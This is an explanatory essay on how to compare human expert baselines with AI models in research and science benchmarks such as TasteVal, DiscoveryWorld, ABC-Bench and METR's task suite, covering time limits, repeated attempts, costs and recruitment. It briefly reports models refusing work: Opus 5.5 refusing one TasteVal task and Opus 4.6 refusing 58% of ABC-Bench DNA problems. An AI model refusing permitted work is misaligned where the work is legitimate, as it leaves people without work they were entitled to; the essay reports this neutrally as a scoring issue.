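An equal time limit may constrain only one side. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta gave models 15 minutes per attempt and found that more time would have added almost nothing, but many people would still be reading the instructions after 15 minutes. How much work a model does in a given time also depends on the hardware and on how many copies run at once, since ten copies running in parallel for 15 minutes do two and a half hours of work.

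Meta gave each model ten attempts at every one of these challenges and counted a success if any attempt worked. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten independent attempts 89% of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. Counting any success as a pass is reasonable when the task confirms the answer, as when a hacking challenge accepts a hidden code. It makes no sense for a multiple-choice test, where ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time. A scientist forecasting an experiment also gets no confirmation until someone runs it.

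Other ways of using repeated attempts have much smaller effects. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and reports the average, which makes the score more precise without giving the model extra chances. OpenAI had models answer each Diamond question 64 times and took the most common answer. This raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%.

Equal rules for submitting answers can also hide unequal effort. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, under the same conditions as the human contestants, with ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points. For each problem, the system wrote many more candidate programs than it could submit and picked the 50 most promising. Submitting 50 at random would have scored about 156 points. With 10,000 submissions per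 problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

Microsoft's 85.5% score also comes from pooling several attempts. Several simulated panels work on each case independently, and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. Comparing that score with the average physician's compares a group with an individual. Microsoft could make a fairer comparison with data it already has. Its physicians produced 764 diagnoses for 56 cases, or almost 14 per case, and combining those into one answer per case would give the physicians a group score too.

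Experts and models can also be matched on money spent. If a physician's time costs $90 an hour, an average case would cost about $18, enough for nearly 120 model runs at the 15 cents per case that Nori and colleagues report. The extra runs would be very valuable if something could check the answers, but would add little if the model could only take a vote among them. The number of runs equivalent to one physician's case also changes whenever model prices or wages do.

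Testers can measure experts and models at several budgets instead of choosing a single exchange rate between them. Zhang and colleagues did this for novices by recording answers every 30 minutes, and Nori and colleagues plotted diagnostic accuracy against spending on tests. If the expert virologists, who scored 22.2%, had recorded answers after 15, 30 and 90 minutes, readers could see how much the time limit lowered their score.

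## Building one environment for experts and models

Evaluators can have experts and models work in one environment, with the same files, tools, limits and scoring rules, instead of matching documents, tools and time separately. This is easiest for research that happens entirely on a computer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 24 experts and 20 models do the same kind of machine-learning research. They wanted to measure "experimental research taste", the skill of designing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, separately from coding skill.

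### How a TasteVal run works

Jaffe and Sherburn keep TasteVal's eight tasks secret so that the answers don't leak into training data, but they published one task they had decided not to use. That task supplies about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and the goal is to pick the 500 million tokens that will best train a small language model. The score is the model's average prediction error across the nine languages, weighted equally. The pool has 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so one decision is how often to repeat the Zulu text.

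The person or model being tested is called the Researcher and may not write or run experiment code. Each experiment goes through the same steps:

1. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. In the published example, the first experiment gives each language an equal share of the training text and repeats the Zulu and Basque pages until their shares are full.
2. A monitoring model checks the description. It rejects descriptions that are too vague to carry out, that dictate the code, or that would reveal the hidden test data. The Researcher can revise and resubmit without losing any computing time.
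3. A coding agent called the Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on one H100, a powerful graphics processor (GPU). Nobody tells the Coder whether it is working for a person or a model.
4. The Coder writes a report, and another monitor checks it for hidden test scores and research advice.
5. The Researcher reads the report, including a score on a validation set, and designs the next experiment.

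While an experiment runs, the Researcher can watch its training curves, cancel it, or question a "Liaison", a model that can see what the Coder is doing. At the end, the Researcher picks one result to submit, and its score on the hidden test set is the final score.

Experts and models both have 40 GPU hours and 120 clock hours. GPU hours count only while the GPU is busy, so reading and thinking use none. The Researcher can run only one experiment at a time. No expert reached the 120-hour limit and only 1.3% of model runs did, so GPU time was the limit that mattered in practice.

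The experts had research experience related to their tasks and had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task. Beforehand, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Like the models being tested, they had an AI model write their code, so the monitor had to keep research advice out of its reports.

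### Calculating the compute multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is how much less computing a model needs than the experts to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the experts needed to reach score s / GPU hours the model needed to reach score s

Here s is the lower of the two final scores. Jaffe and Sherburn rescale the scores so that a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the expert baseline's final score is 1. In their worked example, the expert finishes at 1 after 40 hours. The model passes 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5, so s is 1 and the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If a weaker model had finished at 0.6 after 40 hours, and the expert had passed 0.6 after 10 hours, the model's multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25.

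The multiplier can exaggerate the lead of whichever side finishes higher, because it always counts the full 40 hours for the other side, even if that side reached its best result earlier. If the expert in the worked example had reached 1 after 25 hours and then stopped improving, the multiplier would still be 2, although the expert took only 1.25 times as long as the model, which needed 20 hours.

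Each model has six runs per task. A model's overall figure is the geometric mean of its multipliers, so being four times as efficient on one task and a quarter as efficient on another averages to 1. The table shows results for four leading models, including one that Jaffe and Sherburn tested at three levels of reasoning effort.

| | Compute multiplier | 95% interval | Final score (experts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
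| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum effort | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, medium effort | 0.97 | 0.58 to 1.81 | 1.07 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, low effort | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.93 | 0.92 |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half the experts' computing to reach the same score, but its final score was only 14% higher. Late improvements on these tasks are small and slow, so a modest difference in final score can take many hours of computing. Opus 5.5's multiplier depends little on the 40-hour budget and stays between 2.0 and 2.4 for any cutoff from 10 hours onwards. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and comparing everyone on the other seven gives a multiplier of 2.25.

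The 2.30 comes from an indirect comparison with the experts. A multiplier distinguishes poorly between models that are far better or worse than the reference, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date. For Opus 5.5, that reference is Opus 5.0. They then convert the result into expert units using models that can be compared with both the reference and the experts. The conversion factor varies up to ninefold between tasks, which adds to the uncertainty.

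The results for Opus 5.0 show that the shared limits leave one part of context unmatched, the amount of thinking. The model's multiplier more than doubled between low and maximum effort, and thinking uses no GPU time. When a modified scaffold made the same model keep thinking while its experiments ran, the multiplier rose to 2.11. Opus 5.0 can therefore trail, tie with or lead the experts, depending on how much it thinks between experiments. Experts could also think for as long as they liked within the 120 hours, but nobody varied how long they thought.

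### The best of a few experts

For each task, the expert baseline is the best human attempt, while a model's result is an average over six runs. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task had three experts on average. The comparison is therefore between a typical model run and the best of about three people, so 2.30 probably understates the model's lead over a typical expert.

How much it understates the lead depends on how widely experts vary. Suppose their efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of 2. The best of three experts would then be about 1.8 times as efficient as the typical expert, and the model's multiplier would be about 4.1 against the typical expert and about 1.4 against the best of ten. The size of the lead would depend on how many experts the researchers recruited, even though the model and the experts' average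 ability stayed the same.

Experts' results on this kind of work vary widely. *RE-Bench*, an earlier shared environment for AI research, collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts on seven tasks. About 18% of the attempts scored zero, while 24% matched or exceeded a strong reference solution. With around ten attempts per task, the best score can be far above the average.

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* deals with the same problem in a mathematics competition between several teams and the model o4-mini. Crediting people with every problem that at least one team solved gives them about eight attempts to the model's one. Epoch AI concluded that human performance was probably around 20% to 30%, between that pooled score and a stricter one.

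Keeping only the best expert attempt is still reasonable if the aim is to know whether a model can match a strong specialist. It prevents an expert who was badly matched to the task or lost interest from lowering the baseline. But that attempt should be compared with the best model attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn already calculate results for the best of two or three model runs, chosen by validation score, and could compare these with the best of three experts. They could also compare the average expert with the average model run. Publishing every expert's results would let readers make both comparisons.

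Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the confidence interval by resampling the tasks and the model's runs, so it partly reflects luck in which experts took which task. But it can't correct for comparing a best attempt with an average, or for recruits who were stronger or weaker than experts in general. It is also wide, because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs between tasks by a factor of ten or more.

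### Withholding the scoring rule

Researchers often have no clean score for whether an experiment worked and have to devise their own measure of progress. To test this, Jaffe and Sherburn made "messy" versions of four tasks. They told the model that a hidden score existed but not how it was calculated, and gave it no validation set or validation scores.

Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 1.12 on the ordinary versions of these four tasks and 0.54 on the messy versions, with an interval of 0.23 to 1.34 for the latter. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both multipliers fell by about half or slightly more, but with four tasks neither drop is statistically significant.

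Both models built their own test sets in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of the training data, and its scores on that part often predicted its hidden test scores poorly.

The experts never attempted the messy versions, so the 0.54 compares a model that had to guess the scoring rule with people who could see their score after every submission. It does not show that experts are nearly twice as efficient as the model when the goal is unclear. If experts also needed twice as much computing without the score, the two would again be about equally efficient. If their experience in devising measures helped them, they might lose much less efficiency than the model did. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge the mismatch and treat the messy multipliers as a lower bound.

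The study has three of the four scores in the crossed design. Measuring the fourth would require new experts, because the original ones already know how their tasks are scored. Two per task would mean eight more people, each working for a week or more.

### People and agents in DiscoveryWorld

Most natural science needs laboratories and equipment, which makes it hard to test a model and a scientist in the same setting. *DiscoveryWorld* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) simulates the laboratory on an imaginary Planet X, a grid of tiles with instruments, objects and characters. It has 120 tasks covering eight topics at three levels of difficulty. In one, the test-taker must start a reactor by tuning it to the frequencies of several crystals, but some of the frequencies are unknown. The test-taker measures the crystals whose frequencies are known, finds which property predicts frequency, and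 uses that relationship to calculate the rest.

Eleven scientists with a master's degree or doctorate took part, along with three agents based on GPT-4o. They worked in the same simulated world but under quite different conditions.

| | Scientists | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| View | A graphical map, 24 tiles by 16 | Text listing objects nearby, by default within three tiles |
| Movement | Step by step | Step by step, or by teleporting to named places and objects already seen |
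| Memory | Their own, plus notes and spreadsheets | Depending on the agent, up to about 40 recent steps or a short running summary |
| Preparation | A tutorial, which they had to complete to be hired | None |
| Limit per task | One hour | 1,000 steps or $125 |
| Earlier tasks | Remembered | Forgotten |

The scientists attempted only the normal and hardest levels because Jansen and colleagues worried that the easy versions would give away the others. They completed 66% of these tasks on average, while the agents completed between 15% and 18%. The scientists also found 55% of the explanations behind the results, but no agent found more than 14%.

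Some of that gap came from the agents' difficulty operating the simulation. Jansen and colleagues gave the agents ten kinds of simple test that involved no discovery. Overall, the agents passed between 44% and 64% of these tests, but only one agent could walk through a series of doors, and it succeeded only 20% of the time. The tutorial had already screened out any human scientist who could not navigate the simulation.

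Teleporting was meant to make up for this weakness, but it also makes steps a poor way to compare agents with people. The scientists took an average of 717 steps per task, 628 of them movement. On the hardest version of a task about an illness among colonists, they averaged 3,458 steps, far more than the agents' limit. An agent that teleports can do much more with 1,000 steps than a person who walks, but we can't tell how much more without running the agents both with and without teleporting.

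The scoring of explanations also differed. Software checked task completion for both sides, but GPT-4o scored the agents' explanations by answering yes-or-no questions about their records, while people graded the scientists' notes by hand and could award half marks. The gap in explanation scores is too large to be mostly due to this difference, but a close result would have been hard to interpret.

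Agents have since become much better at simulated discovery. In *Unsatz* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 simulated worlds and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38. These worlds differ from the tasks the scientists took, so the agents' scores cannot be compared with the scientists' 66%. Running a current agent on the scientists' tasks would give a fairer comparison.

The choice of what to score still matters, because a test that scores only predictions can miss a gap between models and experts in finding the mechanism behind the observations. In *EurekaBench* (2026), another test of scientific discovery, Claude Fable 5.1's predictions were about as accurate as those from human scientists' solutions (47.4% and 48.8%), but it scored 29.8% on finding the mechanism, compared with the scientists' 63.7%.

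### Shared workspaces in business

Two benchmarks from late 2026 use shared workspaces for business tasks. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the test-taker builds an AI agent for a company, such as one that checks supplier invoices. The test-taker can interview a simulated customer, who gives details only when asked. The finished agent then handles cases that the test-taker has not seen.

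Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. Unlike the experts in TasteVal, they could use an AI assistant, Claude Code running Opus 4.8. Srivastava and colleagues compared them with Opus 4.8 working alone, so the comparison mainly shows what a person adds to the model. When working alone, the model used a scaffold that the researchers had written instead of Claude Code. On the benchmark's main measure, Opus 4.8 scored higher in Claude Code (43.2%) than in that scaffold (34.9%), which may explain some of the human advantage.

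The size of the human lead in these results also depends on whether only the best attempt counts. Averaged over the seven tasks, people scored about 58% and the model 54%, with the model ahead on three tasks. Counting only the better of the two human attempts raises the human score to 66%, which widens the human lead from 4 points to 12 and leaves the model ahead on just one task.

*FDE-Gym* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 95 tasks in which an engineer improves a customer's working system. People can use the same workspaces as models, question the same simulated staff and have the same software grade their work. The team is still collecting a human baseline.

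FDE-Gym can already isolate the effect of instructions on models, because 20 of its tasks come in four versions that differ only in their instructions. When the instructions stated the problem, the rules and the scoring method, the three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.82, where 1 is the score of an expert-written solution. When the instructions stated only the problem, they scored between 0.39 and 0.62. Also making the request vague or misleading had little further effect on average.

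The experts now taking part receive only the least informative instructions. Their scores will show how people and models compare when the customer's request may be wrong. Finding out whether people would gain as much as the models from knowing the rules would require experts to attempt the fully specified versions too.

### What stays unequal

Even with the same files and limits, experts and models differ in how familiar they are with the tools. TasteVal's records give some idea of how much this matters. In the baseline attempts, the monitor rejected about 12% of experts' proposed experiments, compared with 2% of Opus 5.5's. Three-quarters of the experts' rejections were for leaving out necessary details. Their rejection rate was 69% lower in the last 10 GPU hours than in the first 10, so they were still learning how to brief the Coder during the scored run. Rejections used up their working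 time but not their GPU time. An unscored practice task would remove some of this disadvantage, just as knowing the project beforehand would have saved METR's contractors time.

The interface can also suit one side better. Reports in TasteVal must include a table of data with every image, so that people and models can both read the results. But the Researcher never sees the code, which may be a greater handicap for people who normally inspect it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect on one model by having Opus 4.8 do the whole job, including the coding. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it directed the Coder, and chance could easily explain the difference. No expert worked without the Coder, however. In DiscoveryWorld, evaluators could measure the effect of the interface by giving some scientists the agents' text lists instead of the map.

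People and models may also use the same tool differently. All 24 experts questioned TasteVal's Liaison, asking a median of 28 questions per run. Only 69% of model runs included any questions, and the median among those runs was four. In AppSci-Bench, people kept returning to the simulated customer as they worked, while Opus 4.8 tended to ask its questions before building. People obtained 83% of the customer's requirements, and the model obtained 59%. Evaluators can easily record these differences but shouldn't remove them, because knowing when to ask is part of the ability being tested.

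Evaluators can easily vary a model's memory but not a person's. TasteVal limits a model's working context to 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, and compresses or drops older material beyond that. In preliminary tests, models with much larger limits did no better. Evaluators can take away a person's notes, but the person will still remember earlier tasks. A scientist who had solved the normal version of DiscoveryWorld's reactor task would start the hardest version with a good idea of what to look for.

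Slow reading is only a small disadvantage for people in TasteVal, because it uses no GPU time and the wall-clock limit was loose. It can still lower an expert's score if it leads them to skip material. Total time is a poor measure of this effect. Experts worked a median of 67 hours and the median model run lasted 48, but models spent most of that time waiting for experiments, and experts may have been doing something else while theirs ran. Logging which reports each side opened, and for how long, would be more informative.

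Fatigue is the hardest difference to isolate. An expert who improves more slowly after 50 hours may be tired, or may have already found the easy improvements. Comparing early and late work doesn't separate the two, and the falling rejection rate shows that practice can make later work better. Evaluators could randomly assign some experts to shorter working days with the same total hours and compare their results, but with three experts per task, only a very large effect would be detectable.

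## Recruiting experts and repeating the test

An expert's run on TasteVal cost $9,123 on average, while a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn include AI and computing costs in both figures, and the expert figure also includes salary at $119 an hour. Salary probably accounts for most of the difference, since the full 40 GPU hours cost only $100 at the rate they used.

If each of the 24 experts did one run, the human baseline cost about $219,000. Opus 5.5's 42 runs, six on each of the seven tasks it accepted, cost about $12,000. Evaluators can reuse the expert runs when a company releases a new model, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared 20 models with the same runs. But checking the baseline with 24 different experts would cost another $219,000. Halving the uncertainty that comes from having so few experts would take about 96 experts, at a total cost of roughly $876,000.

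Evaluators can also make model runs cheaper without changing what the runs measure. In preliminary tests, a small change to TasteVal's scaffold cut the Researcher's AI bill to about a fifth without affecting performance. Evaluators could save experts' time by allowing them more help from AI, but that would change what the baseline measures.

METR faced similar costs. In a reply to the post *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the time-horizon paper's authors wrote that the team had spent over $150,000 on human attempts at its tasks and had made as few tasks as it could. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the task collection, raising the number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Only five of the 31 had measured human times, down from six of the original 14, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

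### The ABC-Bench baseline

*ABC-Bench* paid biologists $200 per finished task for its baseline, so the 34 usable results cost about $7,000 in fees, less than one expert run on TasteVal. The biologists had a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of work in molecular biology and two years of Python programming. They worked 175 hours in total and produced 9 to 13 usable results on each of three tasks. One task was to design pieces of DNA that would join into a longer sequence, and another was to write a program for a laboratory robot.

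If the 175 hours include two incomplete submissions that the team dropped, each attempt took 4.9 hours on average, so the five-hour limit probably cut some of them short.

On the DNA assembly task, the biologists averaged 0.33 out of 1, while the models averaged between 0.70 and 1.00. These averages and the percentiles the team published for each model among the 12 biologists fit a set of scores in which seven biologists got zero, four got about 0.75 and one got full marks. If that is right, the median score was zero, and a model could beat the median biologist with any score above zero. A zero from someone with a PhD in the field may well reflect trouble with the code more than with the biology, and the team found coding errors in several submissions.

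The biologists and models also worked under different conditions, which affected the measured gap in both directions.

| | Biologists | Models | Likely effect on the models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | An earlier version with more guidance | A simpler version, refined on models | Unclear |
| Web access, DNA task | Anything except AI | No search tool | Smaller |
| Robot simulator | None mentioned | Supplied, with instructions to test the program in it | Larger |
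| Manual for the robot task | Available online | Copy supplied, because the models' web tool could not fetch it | Little or none |
| Answer required, DNA task | A program that works on any sequence | A finished design for one sequence | Larger |
| Simple syntax errors | Corrected before grading | No correction mentioned | Smaller |
| Missing results | Two incomplete submissions dropped | Refusals dropped | Unclear |

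Dropping a failed submission can change the average noticeably in a small sample. The biologists' nine results on the robot task averaged 0.20. If one of the incomplete submissions was for that task and had been scored as zero, the average would have been 0.18.

Excluding refusals had a much larger effect. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the DNA problems and got full marks on the rest, so counting refusals as zero would lower its score from 1.00 to about 0.42. Excluding them makes sense in a security test, which is meant to measure what the model is able to do, but a laboratory that wanted the work done would have to count them.

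Evaluators could measure several of these effects without recruiting anyone. ABC-Bench's software can still give models the biologists' version of the instructions, and evaluators could rerun the robot task without the simulator. Measuring how much the test conditions lowered the biologists' performance would take more expert time. The ABC-Bench team thinks the biologists would have done better with their usual tools, such as a dedicated DNA design program, and with feedback on their first task before starting the next.

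### Finding the right people and keeping them

Even a well-funded team may not find enough suitable experts. *DeepFact* (2026) is a benchmark for checking claims in AI-written research reports. Its team recruited people with PhD-level expertise and gave them reports only on topics in which they had published as first author. The experts still judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Having several experts check each claim would help, but the team considers this impractical because so few people share any one specialty.

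When specialists are scarce, evaluators may recruit generalists or less experienced practitioners instead. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of industrial maintenance decisions, working practitioners averaged 45.0% and 29 models averaged 56.0% on the same 40 questions. The practitioners lacked the certifications and the 10 to 15 years' experience of the specialists who had written the underlying rules, so the team claims only that leading models exceed practitioners like these. *SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar compromise in an earlier dataset, for which models judged whether each of 8,400 scientific claims was feasible and a generalist checked 100 of the judgments.

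Recruiting internationally makes the pool of experts larger. In the SciPredict baseline by Sehwag and colleagues, only a third of the experts were from the United States, and others came from countries including Argentina, the United Kingdom, Mexico and Colombia. Recruiting abroad helps less if the test requires a particular machine or an in-person session.

Licences can be an obstacle even when experts are available. A biologist may use commercial sequence-editing software under a university licence that does not cover paid outside work. Repositories of human genetic data often approve researchers by name for a stated project, so each new baseliner might need a separate application, and sending the data to an AI company's servers might break the terms. METR has a related problem when it tests open models on its private tasks, because it must find a hosting company it can trust not to keep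 any of the data.

Experts also need time to prepare. Each of the 24 TasteVal experts read for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At $119 an hour, that would come to between $11,000 and $46,000 in total, so the reading alone may have cost as much as Opus 5.5's entire evaluation. Without it, the experts would have had less chance to catch up with models trained on much of the same literature.

A flat fee gives experts little financial reason to do more than the minimum. ABC-Bench paid for "reasonable effort" and lists motivation among the likely reasons for the wide spread in scores. Paying for results can create other problems. METR let its contractors abandon tasks when they were making no progress, and calculated human times only from successful attempts. It left out failures because they often had causes unrelated to the task's difficulty, but acknowledges that including them would raise the measured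 length of its tasks.

The post about METR's paper describes a worse incentive. Nobody had completed the contributor's task under METR's supervision, so METR's estimate relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. Both earned more if that number was higher. The contributor trusts the tester, but points out that METR's data list the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

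The DeepFact team paid its experts in full only if they passed hidden tests, which rewards careful work without rewarding slowness. However, hidden tests need questions with known answers, and answering these leaves experts less time for the real questions.

Some experts also drop out before finishing. For *ResearchQA* (2025), a benchmark of research questions, 46 PhD students and postdoctoral staff signed up to assess the questions at $25 an hour, and 31 finished. Of those, 15 specialised in language processing, two in physics and one in genetics. In a field with only one or two experts, one dropout can remove half or all of the baseline. Those who stay may also differ from those who leave, for example by having more free time or finding the questions easier.

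### Experts who normally work with AI

Many experts no longer want to work without AI. METR (2026) began a second study of software developers in August 2025, randomly allowing or barring AI on each task they submitted. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was barred. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common, but METR attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI.

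Scientists may rely on AI less than these developers do, but the same selection effect would distort a scientific baseline. If the experts who agree to work without AI are those whose work suffers least without it, the baseline will be too high for experts in general. It will be too low if the busiest and strongest experts decline. METR suggests shorter, more intensive sessions at higher pay, which might reduce the problem but would make baselines even more expensive.

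Experts who agree to work without AI may use it anyway, which would raise the human score and hide part of the models' lead. Self-reports are a poor check. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), an experiment on writing image descriptions, 13 of 208 participants reported using a tool like ChatGPT. Participants could then earn a $1 bonus by correctly predicting whether a detector would flag any of their descriptions as AI-written, and 29 predicted that it would. Some of the 29 may have distrusted the detector rather than used AI.

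Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used keystrokes and pasted text to look for AI use among 250 people taking online surveys. They suspected AI use by under 10% of participants on the recruitment platform Prolific and over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. On Prolific, they found no sign of AI use among 50 people whom they had simply asked to avoid it. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copy and paste reduced suspected AI use but also lowered the quality of the answers. The participants were members of the public paid $1.25 for a five-minute survey, so the percentages are weak evidence about biologists paid $200. Still, the results suggest that where evaluators recruit matters at least as much as how they try to prevent AI use.

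ABC-Bench's screenshots can miss an expert using a model on a phone. Comparing submissions with models' answers works best when models write in a distinctive way, and it would reveal almost nothing on a multiple-choice test, because everyone who knows the answer gives the same one. The most useful help may also leave no text to compare. One participant in the image experiment wrote her own descriptions but asked ChatGPT what a person in a picture was using an umbrella for, and an expert could similarly ask a model one key question about a protocol. In-person sessions would prevent most of this, but they limit recruitment to people who live nearby or can travel.

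### How baselines age

A human baseline records how particular people did with the software and web pages of the time. When those change, evaluators can usually test models again. METR launches about 1,000 runs for each model, which should take roughly a day but takes one to two weeks once it has fixed faults and checked for cheating. To repeat the human baseline, evaluators have to recruit new experts, because the original ones remember the questions.

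The January 2026 update to METR's tasks led to this kind of mismatch. METR changed the definitions of 40 tasks but revised the human times for only 13, so the other 27 kept times that predated the new definitions. Many of the changes may have been too small to matter, though a clearer description could save a person a good deal of time on a short task.

METR also moved its tests to new software. On the same set of tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78 minutes. Both models had done significantly better with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them. In AppSci-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues told Claude Opus 5 to build its own tests and improve its agent against them. It scored 44.7% in their scaffold and 59.1% in Claude Code, which did not apply the same limits. Without those instructions, it scored 55.7% in their scaffold and 51.7%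 in Claude Code. A change of scaffold alone can therefore widen or narrow a model's lead over an old human baseline.

Some comparisons become impossible to repeat once a company withdraws a model. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, in part because companies had withdrawn some of the others. In TasteVal, every expert and model worked through a Coder based on Claude Opus 4.8, and Jaffe and Sherburn warn that changing the Coder could change the results. If Anthropic withdraws Opus 4.8, neither new experts nor new models will be able to work under the original conditions.

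Scientific knowledge changes too. Costello and colleagues point out that a claim can become feasible once someone invents a new technique. They recommend that benchmarks record the date of each judgment and that test-takers use only information available by that date. Evaluators can try to apply this cutoff to a model by choosing one trained on older data and blocking newer web pages, but they can't make human experts forget recent papers. A question that was new when experts attempted it may also have its answer online a year later.

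Keeping tasks secret protects them from some of these problems but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Only Jaffe and Sherburn, or people they trust with the tasks, can recruit a second group of experts for TasteVal. Some benchmarks solve this for models by having developers submit a whole system, which the organisers then run on hidden questions. Similarly, an independent team could test its own experts under a confidentiality agreement. That would check the human baseline without publishing the tasks, although each new group of experts could leak them.

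Poor records can make even a public test impossible to repeat. *HumanVQA* looked for 14 pieces of information in each of 101 benchmark reports. Of the 49 reports with a human baseline, only one gave the screen resolution, a basic detail for questions about images.

### Making baselines cheaper to repeat

The simplest way to save money is to test experts on only some of the questions. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law, experts who had not helped write or review the tasks attempted 96 of them (20%). This was enough to reveal minor faults in about a tenth of those tasks and to show that the writers had overestimated the time needed, which averaged 1.37 hours rather than 1.70.

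A subset of questions works as a baseline if evaluators choose it at random and compare experts and models on the same questions. DiagnosticIQ did this with 40 questions, which were too few to separate the top scorers. Seven models scored higher than the best practitioner, but none by a statistically significant margin. The time saved by using a subset is most useful for having more experts answer each question. FrontierScience has 60 public research questions, which Wang and colleagues designed to take at least three to five hours each, so one expert answer to every question would take at least 180 to 300 hours. In about the same number of hours, four experts could each answer the same 15 randomly chosen questions, which would also show how much experts differ.

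Saved search results could keep tests that allow web access usable for longer. Evaluators would store the pages that experts and models might need, then have everyone search that archive instead of the live web. Meta did something similar for its models when it loaded a search tool with the papers behind LitQA2. An archive keeps out AI-written summaries and answers published after it was made. But it holds only what someone thought to save, so an expert who tries an unusual and clever query may find nothing. The search also becomes too easy if most of the archived papers are relevant. The archive should therefore include pages from several people's trial searches and plenty of irrelevant material. Publishers' licences may prevent evaluators from sharing it.

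Evaluators can preserve the rest of the environment more completely. AppSci-Bench runs its tasks in containers, which package software and data so they work the same way on another computer. A container can keep an old version of a DNA library available for years, but it can't preserve a model that runs on a company's servers. Evaluators who need an AI assistant in the environment could store a copy of one with public weights. It may be weaker than the best commercial model, but both experts and models could still use it later.

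Recording what the experts did is also valuable. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about industrial machines, includes an expert's answer to each of 102 questions, along with an explanation, the code that produced the answer and the code's output. Another team can check these answers or find out whether a mistake came from the reasoning or the code. Such records can't replace testing new people, though, and published solutions can end up in training data. Evaluators could release the records for some questions and keep the others private.

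Several teams could also pool their baselines, with each testing a few experts on the same questions. Ten teams with three experts each would have 30, more than any of them could easily afford alone. Pooling especially helps with narrow specialties, since one university may have only two suitable people. The teams would need to agree on tools, time limits, pay and rules about AI before anyone starts. Otherwise a difference between teams could come from their methods, as could the difference between ABC-Bench's biologists and models. Each team should test some experts on shared questions to reveal such differences, and should publish individual scores.

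Evaluators can learn more from each expert through staged access, in which the expert answers again after each new piece of help. They could follow SciPredict's two rounds with a third that adds search and a fourth that adds AI, saving the answer each time. The later answers take less time than new ones because the expert has already thought about the question. The drawback is the retest effect, which evaluators can estimate with a small control group. In a specialty with few willing experts, staged access with a control group may be the only practical way to learn how much background or tools help. The unaided rounds have to come before the AI round, because an expert who has seen an AI's answer can't go back to working unaided on that question.

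## Choosing what to match and reporting it

Evaluators can rarely match every component of context because expert time is expensive, and they can't erase a scientist's memory of earlier tasks. They have to decide which components matter for their question and report how the others differed between the experts and the models.

### Three standards of equality

An equal comparison can mean the same materials for both sides, the same opportunity to become informed, or each side in its own best working conditions. The following test and its scores are invented to show how much the choice can matter. A laboratory wants an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a reaction, to survive more heat. It plans 100 new versions, each with one amino acid (a building block of the protein) swapped for another. The test-taker predicts whether each version will withstand heat better, worse or about as well as the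 original, so guessing gets about 33% right.

| Standard | Biologists work with | The model works with | Biologists | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same materials | A four-page briefing | The same briefing | 45% | 55% |
| Same opportunity to become informed | A day with an archive of papers and a viewer for protein structures | Search of the same archive, and code to analyse the same structures | 58% | 60% |
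| Own best working conditions | Their usual software, colleagues and laboratory records | The best available scaffold, with software that predicts protein stability | 70% | 64% |

Giving both sides the same materials tests which side draws better conclusions from them. Neither side can win by having better sources, and another team can easily repeat the test because the briefing is a document. The standard fails when one side can't use the material. For example, a biologist can learn little from a file of atomic coordinates without software to display the structure.

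In *HumanVQA*, people answered a sample of two-option questions from V\*, a benchmark that depends on fine detail in high-resolution images. They read each question first and looked at the image for as long as they liked, but scored only 60.6% when guessing would get 50%. The published human score on V\* is 98.95%. A likely reason for the gap is that the targets were too small to make out at a fixed size on the screen.

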